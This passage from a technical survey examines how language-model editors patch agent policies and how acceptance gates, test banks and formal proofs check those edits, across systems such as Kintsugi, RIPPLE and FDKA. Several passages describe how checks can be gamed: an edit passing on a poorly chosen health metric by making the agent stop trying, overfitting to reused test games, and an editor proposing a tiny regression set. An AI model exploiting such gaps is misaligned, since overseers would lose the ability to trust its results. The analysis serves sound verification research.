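The model returns a patch in JSON, a standard data format, with at most 16 updates. Each update specifies a rectangular block of cells and either shifts its price levels by a whole number of steps or sets them all to one value. The main description of the method mentions only shifts, but the list of settings allows both. For example, a patch could raise the price by one step for the first 10 time divisions, the upper 15 inventory divisions and all 10 markets, which would change 1,500 cells. The model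 cannot change the simulator, the scoring or the boundaries between cells. Unlike Kintsugi's editor, which can introduce a new concept by adding a predicate, it cannot introduce new concepts.

The prompt describes how the current prices differ from those of a reference pricing rule in 12 broad regions of the table. For the regions it lists, it gives the distribution of prices under both policies, the average gap and a recommended direction of change. It leaves out revenue, occupancy, the code of the reference rule and the price that rule would choose in any particular state. Most of the diagnosis is therefore done before the model is called, and the model then chooses the blocks and the size of each change.

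Zhu and Chang relied on many attempts. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small and cheap model, from the same starting table 125 times, with 20 patches per run:

$$125 \times 20 = 2{,}500 \text{ candidate policies}.$$

All 2,500 patches were valid, and they produced 480 different policies. Each run could make at most $20 \times 16 = 320$ updates, far fewer than the number of cells, so the model had to change cells in large blocks. Every valid patch took effect, and software kept the best-scoring policy from each run. Kintsugi, by contrast, tests each change before building on it.

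The selected policy earned $108.47 per available room. Two search programs that used the same grammar and nearly as many trials, but no language model, earned $93.90 and $99.70. However, a price table built mechanically from the diagnostics earned $107.90, so the diagnostics already contained most of the information needed.

### How much comes from the model

*ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026), a study of video streaming, offers a cleaner comparison because it changes the editor and keeps the same acceptance test. Its system has five existing programs for choosing video quality, and a short list of if-then rules selects which one is in control. When a new kind of network appears, a model rewrites the rules, and a simulation determines whether the new version is deployed. No model runs during streaming. The score rewards picture quality and subtracts penalties for stalls and sudden changes in quality.

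| Editor | Final score | Rule sets simulated per proposal |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial rules) | 1.427 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.794 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.782 | 1 |
| Evolutionary search | 1.771 | about 63 |
| Claude Haiku | 1.739 | 1 |

Evolutionary search, which makes random changes and keeps the best, achieved about 94% of the improvement that Opus achieved, and it beat Haiku. The rule format and the test can evidently produce much of the improvement without a language model, although Opus had written the initial rules. Evolutionary search was much slower, taking 83 minutes per round compared with 2.6 minutes for Opus.

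A strict format ensures that a proposal is well formed, but its content can still be wrong. When He and Liu asked three models to write the initial rules in three different formats, only Opus followed the measurements in every format. The two smaller models wrote some rules that the measurements did not support and some code that did not compute what it was supposed to.

Software can also diagnose the fault, which leaves the model even less to get wrong. *ANNEAL* (Hakim, Guo and colleagues, 2026) repairs the written procedures of agents that book travel, process orders and handle IT requests. A scoring formula picks the faulty step, then GPT-4o-mini, a small model, writes a patch that adds a precondition, corrects an effect or updates a tool's description. The system accepted every patch and never had to undo one. This is encouraging, but there were few patches to judge by. A run averaged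 one accepted patch in the travel tasks and 2.7 in e-commerce.

The choice of model matters more when the editor has more freedom. In *Turbo Harness* (2026), the editor adapts an agent's harness (the software around the model that acts) and can consult a playbook drawn from earlier searches. With the same playbook, the agent passed 50.0% of tasks when the editor was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 55.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 61.3% with Claude Opus 4.6. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on this kind of editing raised the pass rate with the small model to 64.0%. Editing skill therefore depends on training for the particular kind of edit as well as on general ability.

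The strongest models can write a working policy without a restricted format. In *AutoHarness*, Gemini 2.5 Flash needed 89 rounds of revision on average to write a game policy in unrestricted Python. By November 2026, Zhang, Cui and colleagues had given OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the source code of an environment and let it write and revise the whole policy (*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*). Across a range of games and control tasks, the resulting programs matched or beat policies trained by reinforcement learning, and on some tasks the model needed no trial runs. The programs call no model when they run. With a model this capable, the better reason to keep a restricted format is that people can review each change and undo it separately.

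## How an edit is checked and accepted

A full test of an ALFWorld policy takes 134 games of up to fifty commands each, so discarding bad edits before any game starts saves time. Cao and colleagues run Kintsugi's checks roughly from fastest to slowest, and only edits that pass the fast ones go on to the long test runs.

### Four checks, cheapest first

The applier checks each edit first, without running any games. It catches mistakes of form, such as an operation the layer does not allow, a missing field, or a reference to an undefined predicate, skill or object.

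The next check is a smoke test, a handful of games that show whether the changed policy runs. It catches mismatches between parts that each look correct, such as a skill that sends a command the game does not accept. It can also reveal that the software is still using a cached copy of the old file, in which case every later result would come from the wrong policy.

The verifier then plays the focused bank, which for OpenGoalRecep consists of deposits into closed containers. This check catches edits based on a wrong diagnosis, which are well formed and run without trouble but don't help with the failure. Because the bank is narrow, an edit also gets no credit for easy, unrelated games.

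The protected bank contains tasks that the policy already solves, or a wider set of fresh starting positions. It catches repairs that break something else. Cao and colleagues give the example of a rule that fires whenever the agent is holding an object, which might help with deposits but interfere with the lamp tasks.

Whether an edit enters the knowledge base depends only on its results on the focused and protected banks. Passing the smoke test shows only that the policy runs.

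### The acceptance rule

Let $K$ be the current knowledge base and $K'$ the version with the edit applied. $M_F$ and $M_P$ are the shares of tasks solved on the focused and protected banks, and $H_F$ is the health metric on the focused bank, scaled so that higher is better. The verifier accepts the edit if and only if

$$M_P(K') \ge M_P(K) \quad\text{and}\quad \Big[\, M_F(K') > M_F(K) \ \text{ or }\ \big(M_F(K') = M_F(K) \text{ and } H_F(K') > H_F(K)\big) \Big].$$

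Protected success must not fall, and focused success must either rise or stay level while the health metric rises. The health metric might measure invalid commands, recovery steps or the length of successful runs. If nobody declares it before the test, focused success must rise.

An edit that wins eighteen new games on the focused bank still fails if it lowers the protected bank's total by even one game. However, because the rule compares totals, an edit that breaks one protected game and fixes another leaves $M_P$ unchanged and can pass.

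The second round of ALFWorld editing meets the conditions because the edited policy solved all the lamp tasks and still solved every game solved in the first round.

Robot-arm edits are harder to judge. In one task in RoboSuite, a robot simulator, the arm must pick up a tall cereal box and move it. The policy failed in two of five runs, and the editor traced the failures to the grasp, which did not account for the box's yaw (its rotation about the vertical axis). The edit made the arm grip the box from the side according to its yaw. Focused success rose from 3 of 5 to 5 of 5, and the policy then solved 29 of 30 runs across the wider family of pick-and-place tasks. Cao and colleagues do not give the figure for that family before the edit. The edit satisfied the rule unless the policy had already solved all 30 runs, in which case the edit should have failed.

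In tool_hang, where the arm must fit a frame into a stand and hang a tool on it, the verifier rejected several edits that changed how the arm gripped and inserted the frame. The policy had never succeeded at this task before the edits. Some edits made progress by bringing the frame's tip close to the base of the stand, but the frame's rod never ended up between the walls that should hold it, the tool never ended up on the frame, and success stayed at 0 of 5. The verifier kept the runs as evidence.

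These edits left success unchanged but improved the geometry, which is the situation the health metric is meant for. Cao and colleagues list distance to the goal as a possible health metric. If someone had declared it for this task, at least some of these edits could have passed. The formula is fixed, but when an edit leaves success unchanged, the result depends on what people chose to measure.

### Edits that only work together

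Suppose the rule list is empty and the task is to put a cup on a countertop. The agent needs at least four rules: search for the cup, take it, carry it to the countertop and put it down. With any three of them, it fails every game. A verifier that required each edit to raise the success rate would reject the search rule, restore the empty list, and then reject the rule for taking the cup for the same reason. The list would stay empty even if the editor proposed only correct rules.

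One solution is to judge several edits as a group. The records for GPT-5.5 give success rates only by round, so they do not show that every edit in a group was needed. The first ALFWorld round had eight rules, and the single MetaWorld round had 27 edits. A useless or slightly harmful rule can be accepted alongside seven useful ones if the group as a whole does better.

Testing the policy with each of the eight rules left out in turn would reveal most of the rules that don't help. On the full bank, that would take $8 \times 134 = 1{,}072$ extra games, which is practical when no game needs a model call. Cao and colleagues once ran a similar test on a finished knowledge base. They removed a "round-robin" rule, and the policy still solved 46 of 48 games.

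An edit can also pass on the health metric. The GPT-4o run depended on this, because the first nine of its ten edits won no games and passed only by filling gaps on the verifier's list.

This worked, but for those nine edits the gate was much weaker than the formula suggests. Success was zero, so it could not fall, and the condition on protected tasks could not block anything. Only the applier and the list of gaps filtered the edits. A task schema with its steps in the wrong order might well have filled its gap and passed. The mistake would have shown up only after the tenth edit, when any of ten entries could have been the cause.

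With a badly chosen health metric, an edit can pass by making the agent stop trying. For example, if the metric is "fewer invalid commands" on a bank where the agent never succeeds, a rule that makes the agent type "look" fifty times in a row passes because it removes every invalid command, even though success stays at zero. Declaring the metric in advance stops people from choosing a favorable one afterwards, but it does not ensure that the metric measures progress well.

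*EVISKILL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a third solution for a different kind of policy, a written skill document that a language model reads while it acts. The system keeps two versions of the document. The validated version changes only when a candidate scores strictly higher on a set of validation tasks. The working version also contains provisional edits, and the agent uses it to collect new experience. If a group of edits fails validation, the system tests each edit separately on the stretch of behaviour that prompted it. Edits that pass stay in the working version, where later edits can build on them.

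In the cup example, this would keep the rule for taking the cup because the agent now takes it, even though the task still fails. The accepted policy would stay unchanged until the whole chain worked. Zhou and colleagues chose this design because, when they kept selected edits from groups that had failed validation, the agent did better on the tasks that prompted those edits than it did with the previous validated skill.

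### Testing each edit on top of the earlier ones

Edits can also interfere with each other, so two that work well separately may work badly together. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LOCAL EDITS, GLOBAL RIPPLES*, studied this with RIPPLE, which edits an agent's prompt. The agent repairs workflows, which are files that tell a service what steps to carry out. The agent uses a language model to act, but no model writes the edits. RIPPLE uses fixed rules to diagnose a failure and pick an instruction from a library of 23 that people wrote beforehand.

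RIPPLE first tries each candidate on the starting prompt and drops those that do not help. It then takes the rest in order, best first, and adds each one to the prompt along with every edit accepted so far. The agent replays eight fixed tasks and up to eight others that change as training goes on, three times each. With $\Delta R$ as the change in overall reward and $\Delta C$ as the change in how closely the workflow matches a reference, the gate is

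$$\Delta R \ge -0.05 \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta C \ge -0.10.$$

Instruction F2a told the agent to look up identifiers only for newly added resources and to leave existing ones alone if they appeared valid. Tested alone, it raised the reward on the training tasks by 0.0465. When RIPPLE later tested it as an addition to the current prompt, that prompt already had four new instructions, one of which required the agent to look up the real identifier of every resource. F2a exempted identifiers already in the file, some of which were out of date. On the replay tasks, the share of workflows that the service accepted fell from 35.4% to zero, and RIPPLE rejected the edit.

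A test against the original prompt would have missed this clash. Kintsugi's rule also compares each candidate with the current knowledge base, so it should catch a similar clash if one of the banks contains a task where the clash occurs.

The two gates differ in how much loss they allow. Mao and colleagues allow small losses because the agent's behaviour varies from run to run, and a strict gate on so few tasks would reject useful edits by chance. But small losses can add up. In one sequence, the first accepted edit raised the replay reward from 0.431 to 0.503, and the next three lowered it to 0.496, 0.456 and 0.443. Each loss was within the limit of 0.05, but together they came to 0.060.

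Mao and colleagues then applied two stricter rules to the same candidates, one of which required the reward to rise. Both rules accepted only the first edit. On 39 tasks not used in the editing, the service accepted 70.9% of the workflows from the one-edit prompt and 69.2% of those from the four-edit prompt. The one-edit prompt also produced more correct workflows. In this sequence, the three extra edits seem to have done little except make the prompt longer.

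### Scores, vetoes and trial runs

Hakim and colleagues use a longer series of checks in ANNEAL, their system for repairing the written procedures of booking and order-processing agents. They call the whole pipeline Failure-Driven Knowledge Acquisition, or FDKA. It starts by giving each patch a score,

$$S = 0.40\,p + 0.25\,c + 0.25\,u - 0.10\,r,$$

minus a small penalty if the checks run over their time budget. Here $p$ is plausibility, $c$ is logical consistency, $u$ is the share of similar past failures that the patch would have prevented (with half credit for those it would have eased), and $r$ is risk. FDKA rejects a patch that scores below 0.18. If the score is between 0.18 and 0.5, or the risk is above 0.6, the patch goes to a person.

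In one example, a hotel booking fails because the company card is blocked on the travel dates, and the patch adds a check for blocked cards. Its plausibility is 0.97, its consistency 1.0 and its risk 0.122, and it would have prevented 16 of 20 past failures. The formula gives 0.826. (The paper prints 0.838, which is the sum before the deduction for risk.)

Plausibility, which has the largest weight, measures how probable the patch is under a language model compared with a minimal baseline edit. A plausible and consistent patch can score up to 0.65 even if it would not have prevented any past failure, so the later stages have to stop it.

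Two of those stages can veto a patch. One blocks patches that would allow a prohibited action or weaken an obligation, and the other looks for changes whose effects spread too far through the system. The patch then goes through up to eight trial runs in a sandbox, where it needs a score of at least 80%. If there are too few examples for a full trial, one failure is enough to reject it.

FDKA also monitors patches after accepting them. A patch with $s$ successes in $n$ tasks has a trust score of $(s+2)/(n+3)$, and the system undoes the patch if its score is below 0.3 over ten tasks. Two successes in ten give 0.31 and one gives 0.23, so this rule removes a patch only if it fails at least nine of its first ten tasks, and would keep one that works half the time.

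### When a language model judges part of the evidence

Some checks cannot rely on a success flag. After a replay in EviSkill, the system of Zhou and colleagues, a language model compares the old and new behaviour to judge whether the agent now behaves as the edit intended in one stretch of a task. It returns one of three verdicts: accept, reject, or "reflect", which sends the edit back for revision and another replay. The model's mistakes have limited effect because an edit still needs a measured gain on the validation tasks to enter the validated skill. However, the model can discard a good edit before that test or keep a poor one in the working version.

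Free-text answers raise a similar difficulty, because they can be incomplete or out of date as well as right or wrong. *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba product that answers questions about sport. A feedback engine checks the claims in each answer against the evidence and traces errors to their source. Edits to the prompts and skills then go through an independent audit of their text and a paired replay that compares behaviour with and without the edit. The final selection is based on a joint replay, and regression tests come before release. Over 30 rounds of editing, the overall performance score rose by 10.8 points, an average of about a third of a point per round, which would be hard to detect in any one round if the grading varied even slightly.

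Kintsugi avoids this problem on ALFWorld because both the executor and the success test are deterministic. The same knowledge base gives the same result in the same game, so any difference between the two runs must come from the edit. That is why the rule can reject an edit that loses even one game, while RIPPLE needs its tolerance. Anyone can also repeat the test and should get the same result.

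The explanation that Kintsugi's editor writes also has no effect on the verifier's decision, because the verifier only counts wins and computes the health metric. EviSkill's judge, however, receives the proposed edit and the evidence for it along with the replay, so a convincing but mistaken explanation might affect the verdict.

Making a verifier deterministic does not help with choosing what it should measure. If its health metric is poor, it will make the same mistake every time. For a sports question, there may be no simple program that can tell a good answer from a bad one. In that case, it is better to use a fallible judge than a program that precisely measures the wrong thing.

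### What a perfect acceptance rate shows

The published records differ greatly in how often the gate turned an edit down:

| Record | Edits judged | Accepted | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kintsugi, GPT-4o on ALFWorld | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| FDKA, ordinary tasks | about 14 | all | 0 |
| FDKA, changes to authentication | 6 | 0 | 6, sent to a person |
| RIPPLE, four main runs | 20 | 13 | 7 |

Cao and colleagues give a complete count of proposals and rejections for only one construction run, the one in the Kintsugi row. Hakim and colleagues report that FDKA accepted every patch across 27 runs, but 18 of those runs used two comparison agents that make no patches. The other nine runs produced about 14 patches in total.

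In both records with no rejections, a program that accepted every well-formed edit would have built the same policies. The records therefore show that the proposals were good enough to reach the reported scores, but they provide almost no evidence about the gate's effect. Hakim and colleagues tested that effect directly by switching off the two vetoes while keeping the trial runs. Success rates and the number of accepted patches did not change in either the travel or the e-commerce tasks.

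It is reasonable to expect few rejections in both cases, because GPT-4o was working through the verifier's list of gaps and many of FDKA's patches were simple updates after a tool had changed its input format. A gate could still be useful on harder proposals, but showing this would require testing it on edits that should fail.

Hakim and colleagues tested FDKA on six order-processing tasks in which the tool began to require a new kind of login token. The obvious patch was to switch to the new token. FDKA sent the patch to a person all six times, so none of the tasks recovered. With all the safeguards off, the system accepted the patch on the first task and all six recovered. The safeguards worked as intended, since a change to authentication arguably deserves human review. But the patch was a working repair, so the test shows only that FDKA recognises a sensitive category of edit, not that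 it can recognise a bad one. In a second test, FDKA made the expected decision on all eight artificial patches, some of which were unsafe. This is better evidence, although eight patches are very few and the paper gives two different breakdowns of the decisions.

Cao and colleagues test their applier by feeding it malformed edits and checking that it refuses them. They don't describe testing the verifier with edits that are well formed but harmful. An easy test would be to swap OpenGoalRecep and DepositHeld in the finished policy and see whether the protected bank catches it. The verifier did reject real proposals in the robot-arm experiments. One edit, which always fitted the square nut before the round one, solved one starting position but broke another. However, they don't give the totals needed to calculate a rejection rate.

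RIPPLE rejected about a third of its candidates, so its gate clearly affected the result, but it is harder to say whether the gate improved it. On the 39 separate tasks, the service accepted 71.8% of the workflows from a version that skipped the replay gate and accepted six edits. Three single-round versions with the gate, which differed in their choice and weighting of replay tasks, reached 77.8%, 76.1% and 69.2%. Two of the gates helped, and the third seems to have done slightly worse than no gate.

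Even the rejection of F2a looks less clear-cut, because the version that reached 76.1% had accepted both F2a and the instruction it supposedly clashed with. The order of the edits may explain this, or the other edits in the prompt, or chance in a small set of replays. Finding out whether a rejection was right requires running the policy with the rejected edit and measuring the result on tasks that neither the editor nor the gate has used.

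## What an accepted edit guarantees

Kintsugi's verifier accepts an edit after a limited number of test games, but the finished policy has to work in untested games. Cao and colleagues prove three short propositions about what acceptance ensures. They call these "finite-bank guarantees" because the proofs cover only the tasks in the test banks.

### Three propositions and their proofs

The first proposition is type preservation. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the set of well-typed knowledge bases, in which every entry has the fields its layer requires and every predicate, skill or goal that an entry names exists. If the applier returns a new knowledge base instead of refusing the edit, then

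$$K_t \in \mathcal{K} \ \Rightarrow\ \text{Apply}(K_t, \Delta_t) \in \mathcal{K}.$$

The proof splits the entries into two groups. The applier has checked every entry and reference that the edit adds or changes. The other entries were well typed before the edit, which did not change them.

The argument about untouched entries holds only if the edit does not remove or rename anything those entries refer to, a condition missing from the proof. If an edit deleted the predicate `current_openable_closed`, the rule OpenGoalRecep would break even though the edit had not touched it. None of the twelve operations that Cao and colleagues name deletes or renames an entry, so the proof holds for them. Anyone who added a delete operation would have to recheck the whole file after each use.

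Type preservation rules out broken references but not foolish behaviour, since a rule that puts every hot cup in the fridge can still be well typed.

The second proposition is that protected success does not fall. If $P_t$ is the protected bank for edit $t$ and the verifier accepts the edit, then

$$M_{P_t}(K_{t+1}) \ge M_{P_t}(K_t).$$

The proposition also restates the acceptance rule's condition on the focused bank. The proof is that acceptance requires both conditions, so every accepted edit meets them. The proposition therefore adds nothing to the acceptance rule. It relies on the verifier's code being correct and assumes that a policy always gets the same score on the same bank.

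The third proposition is that a rejected edit leaves the policy unchanged, so $K_{t+1} = K_t$. This follows because the update rule keeps the old knowledge base after any rejection. In practice, it holds only if the software correctly restores the saved copy after a failed test. A rejection can still influence later edits, because the editor can learn from it.

### Losses that the second proposition allows

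The acceptance rule compares totals, so an accepted edit can still lose one protected game if it wins another that the policy previously lost. If the policy already wins every protected game, no new win can offset a loss, and the guarantee covers each game individually. In ALFWorld, Cao and colleagues protected task families that the policy had already solved completely, so an accepted edit could not lose any of those games.

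Results on the robot-arm banks were less clear-cut. One edit for fitting nuts onto pegs raised focused success from 2 of 5 to 4 of 5, and the edited policy scored 19 of 20 across the wider family of nut tasks. A later edit, which chose the order of the nuts according to the scene, succeeded in all five runs from one set of starting positions and kept an older set at 4 of 5. The totals alone are not enough to tell whether the same four positions in the older set succeeded before and after the edit, or whether the policy lost one and gained another.

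A stricter rule would compare the results task by task:

$$\text{success}_b(K') \ge \text{success}_b(K) \quad \text{for every task } b \in P_t.$$

It needs no extra runs, because the verifier already has the result of each run. But it would reject an edit that won ten new protected games and lost one. Whether that is too strict depends on how much the lost game matters to whoever uses the agent.

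The proposition also covers only one edit at a time. If the protected bank $P$ stays the same throughout, the inequalities link up:

$$M_P(K_0) \le M_P(K_1) \le \cdots \le M_P(K_T).$$

If the protected bank changes between edits, the guarantee from one edit does not carry over to the next. Suppose one edit teaches the agent to open closed cabinets. The next edit breaks that ability but passes because its protected bank contains only lamp tasks. A third edit's protected bank includes the cabinet tasks, but the policy already fails them, so there are no successes on those tasks to protect. All three edits satisfy the proposition, yet the agent can no longer open closed cabinets.

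The next edit can undo the gain on the focused bank unless those tasks join the protected bank. Edits can also reverse each other's improvements in health metrics if each edit declares its own. One edit might reduce invalid commands by making runs longer, and the next might shorten the runs by allowing more invalid commands.

A protected bank that only grows would prevent most of this. It would make each check slower, but a game without model calls takes little time. People should also control what goes into the bank, because the editor proposes the regression set, and an edit can satisfy the proposition with a tiny set that protects almost nothing.

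### How much a perfect score proves

Even a bank that nobody changes is only a sample of the situations the agent could meet. Suppose a policy has a true success rate $p$, meaning the share it would win of all games of the relevant kind. The chance that it wins $n$ independent games in a row is $p^n$. A perfect score is therefore evidence against low values of $p$, because a poor policy would rarely achieve one. The usual one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which a perfect score would have a 5% chance:

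$$p^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For large $n$ this is close to $1 - 3/n$. By the same reasoning, if an edit introduces a fault that affects 2% of situations, a bank of $n$ random games misses it with probability $0.98^n$.

| Games, all won | Lower bound on true success | Chance of missing a fault that affects 2% of situations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 90% |
| 50 | 94.2% | 36% |
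| 134 | 97.8% | 7% |
| 500 | 99.4% | less than 0.1% |

Five successes in five runs is weak evidence that a policy is reliable. In the final robot-arm results, 12 of the 15 RoboSuite tasks have this score. A policy that fails one time in ten would still succeed five times in a row 59% of the time.

These bounds require independent games. Cao and colleagues report 100% on ALFWorld with no variation over five runs. The executor is deterministic, so on a fixed set of games the later runs should reproduce the first. Counting all five runs as 670 separate successes would raise the lower bound to 99.6% without any new evidence.

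The bounds also require that the policy be fixed before anyone sees its results on the test games. The ALFWorld result doesn't meet this condition, because GPT-4o's construction run played the same 134 games eleven times, for a total of 1,474. The final score of 134 out of 134 therefore shows that the editing reached its target on these games, but the 97.8% bound does not apply to it. These games are "unseen" in ALFWorld's terms because their rooms are new, but the construction process used them throughout. GPT-5.5's scores after each round also come from these games.

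### Repeated use of one test set

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how misleading a holdout set, the data reserved for testing, can become after repeated use. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and split them evenly into a training set and a holdout set. The attributes had no relationship to the labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

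A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, and kept only those that showed a similar correlation in the holdout set. The analyst then combined the 500 strongest attributes into one classifier and tested it on the same holdout set. The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on the holdout set but about 50% on fresh data. Each check had selected attributes that fit the holdout set by chance, and the classifier combined their chance correlations.

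*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a deliberate version of this in machine-learning competitions, where a public leaderboard scores each entry on hidden labels. An entrant submits many random sets of answers, keeps those that get more than half the labels right, and takes a majority vote among them. After $k$ submissions scored on $n$ labels, the apparent advantage over guessing grows roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$. In the paper's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The final entry scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but stayed at chance on the other 8,000.

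The Ladder publishes an entrant's new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A score can improve by a fixed margin only a limited number of times, so an entrant learns little even from very many attempts. Kintsugi's gate also compares a candidate with the current version, but a single extra win is enough, and the editor receives much more than a score.

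Both papers limit the damage by counting the different feedback histories that the person or program making the proposals could have received. If ten gates each return only one bit, accept or reject, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible histories. If the editor's random choices are fixed beforehand, each history leads to one final policy, so the process can end in at most 1,024 policies, and the list of those policies does not depend on which games are in the bank.

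A single policy with success rate $p$ wins all 134 games with probability $p^{134}$. The chance that at least one of 1,024 such policies does so is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is called a union bound. Setting that sum to 5% gives

$$1{,}024 \times p^{134} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{low}} = \left(\frac{0.05}{1{,}024}\right)^{1/134} \approx 0.93.$$

Ten one-bit answers thus lower the bound from 97.8% to about 93%. Richer feedback costs far more:

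| What the editor learns from each of ten checks | Possible histories | Lower bound after 134 wins out of 134 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 97.8% |
| accept or reject | $2^{10}$ | 93% |
| the number of games won | $135^{10}$ | 68% |
| which games it won | $2^{1340}$ | 0.1% |

Kintsugi's editor gets more information than any row of this table assumes, because it reads traces of failed games. A trace can record the receptacles in the room, where the cup was and every command the agent tried. With that much information, counting histories gives no useful guarantee.

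However, these are worst-case figures, which assume that the editor could use every bit to fit the policy to the test games. GPT-4o's ten general schemas leave little room for memorising 134 separate rooms. The MetaWorld results also suggest that such fitting has little effect. The policy succeeded in 2,466 of 2,500 runs with one set of starting positions and 2,458 with a held-out set, a difference well within chance. Three tasks fell from 50 out of 50 to 49, so a policy can pass all 50 runs of a task and still fail from other starting positions.

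Blum and Hardt found something similar in a real photo-rating competition with 1,785 scored submissions, where the public scores were not noticeably inflated. They suggest that people who use a leaderboard only to check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one are in effect already following the Ladder. Kintsugi's policy is likely to do very well on new ALFWorld games built from the same templates because its rules are so general. Its perfect score on reused games cannot provide the usual statistical support for that prediction.

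If the finished policy won 134 new games on its first attempt, the lower bound of 97.8% would apply. ALFWorld also has 3,553 training games, so the policy could be built without using the test set. The editor could read rollouts from 553 of them, while the verifier kept the other 3,000 hidden and returned only accept or reject. After a hundred such answers, a perfect score on the hidden games would still give a lower bound of 97.6% for games of that kind. The 134 test games could then be used for a single final run.

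*The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes much the same division for scientific research, with scientists exploring one set of data freely and confirming their findings on a second set that returns only yes-or-no responses. Dwork and colleagues show that a limit on failures helps further. If the process had to stop at its first rejection, ten gates would allow only 11 histories instead of 1,024, and the bound for 134 wins would be 96%. The limit has to be set in advance, so a run that happens to contain no rejections does not qualify.

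### Proof for every case

No test bank, however large, contains every case. A proof can cover them all if someone defines which cases count and what each action does. For the cup task, a simple proof needs only arithmetic. Suppose that the agent needs at most two commands to search a receptacle, one to go there and one to open it, and that no command fails. After finding the cup, it needs at most six more: take the cup, go to the microwave, heat the cup, go to the cabinet, open it and put the cup inside. In a room with $n$ receptacles, the policy must succeed within the fifty-command limit if

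$$2n + 6 \le 50, \quad\text{that is, if } n \le 22.$$

The proof covers every arrangement of objects in every room with up to 22 receptacles. It also reveals a possible problem in larger rooms that a thousand games in small rooms would never show. But it applies to the real task only if the commands do what it assumes. If the microwave sometimes failed to heat the cup, for example, the proof would no longer apply.

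#### A perfect player with a losing position

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used a computer to produce proofs of this kind for learned policies. Their method, VIPER, starts with a neural network that already performs well and trains a decision tree to imitate it. A decision tree is a branching set of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, so it resembles Kintsugi's rules more than a neural network does. In each round, VIPER runs the current tree, has the network label the states the tree reaches with the right actions, and trains a new tree on all the labels so far. States where a wrong action would have worse consequences get more weight.

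One test was a simplified version of Pong in which a ball bounces around a box and a paddle guards the bottom edge. The network scored perfectly over 50 games, and a tree with 31 nodes also played perfectly. Bastani and colleagues then used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to check the tree and the equations of motion for a starting position from which the ball would fail to return safely. Z3 found one near the side of the screen, where the paddle could move back and forth and miss the ball. This fits the statistics above, since even 50 wins in 50 independent games give a lower bound of only 94% on the win rate.

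Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One added a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in the problem region, much like a high-priority rule in Kintsugi. The other made the paddle slightly longer. After either repair, Z3 found no losing position, which proved that the controller never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

The specification is that the ball never gets past the paddle. The environment model includes exact equations for the ball and paddle, a minimum vertical speed for the ball, and bounces that don't slow it down. The proof shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the box always comes back up within 40 steps. Repeating the argument covers a game of any length.

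For the real Atari version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no such equations, so they could not prove that the policy wins. Instead they checked robustness, meaning that small changes in the measured state do not change the chosen action. Checking robustness requires no model of the game, but it is a much weaker property because a robust policy can still make the wrong move. The check took less than three seconds around each of five random states. A tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

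The cart-pole proof, about balancing a pole on a moving cart, needed two simplifications. It covers only the first ten time steps, and it replaces the true equations with a linear approximation that is accurate while the pole is nearly upright.

A policy that a solver can check may still be hard for people to read. The tree for Atari Pong had 769 nodes, and one for a simulated running robot had 9,757. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than those of an earlier imitation method, did not offer the best available trade-off between size and performance. Software can always list the tests that led to an action in a deep tree, but a person cannot work through such a tree unaided, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

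#### Checking every access request

In AutoCedar, a language model writes access rules for an application. Each rule covers a single decision about a single request, so the system does not need to model motion or predict what happens next. Vatsa and colleagues instead need a precise description of the possible requests and of which ones the rules should allow.

The schema supplies the vocabulary, such as users, tracks and the action of downloading. A reviewer approves small statements of the requirements, and software combines them into floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow. A ceiling is the largest set that it may allow. In the album example, one floor contains downloads by band members of tracks that are not under embargo. The ceiling for downloads adds the producer but still excludes embargoed tracks. If $A(P)$ is the set of requests that policy $P$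 allows for one kind of action, each floor $F$ and ceiling $C$ for that action must satisfy

$$F \subseteq A(P) \subseteq C.$$

Cedar's symbolic compiler translates these conditions into logical formulas, and a solver looks for a request that violates them. Vatsa and colleagues tested this by deleting the embargo rule from a finished policy. The solver returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. If the solver finds no violation, the conditions hold for every request the schema can describe, including requests from users who do not exist yet.

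This also removes the risk of overfitting that comes with reusing a test set. AutoCedar can show the model every violation it finds, because the next policy still has to pass for all requests and the model gains nothing by memorising a few. The feedback also helps the model write correct policies. On 100 benchmark tasks, the model satisfied the requirements in 84 when it could see the full target but had only one attempt, in 94 when it could revise its policy using the checker's ordinary messages, and in all 100 when software also indicated whether to tighten or loosen the rules.

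With full feedback, AutoCedar met the supplied target in all 221 tasks of its benchmark, but meeting a target does not guarantee that the target is right. On the 200 cases with an independent reference policy, 197 runs finished, and every finished policy was correctly proved to satisfy the target that AutoCedar had built for it. Nineteen of these policies, about one in ten, differed from the reference, and in all 19 cases the target was wrong. In 16 cases the target required access that the reference denied, in two it ruled out access that the reference allowed, and in one it did both.

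The target covers only actions that the requirements allow or restrict, so if the model adds a rule that permits some other action, no check against the target rejects it. The proof also assumes the application's data is correct. If someone forgets to mark a track as embargoed, even a correct policy will let people download it.

The table compares what each kind of check requires.

| Check | Cases covered | Specification | Environment model |
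|---|---|---|---|
| Kintsugi's verifier | games in the test banks | success signal, sometimes a health metric | none, but the environment must be runnable |
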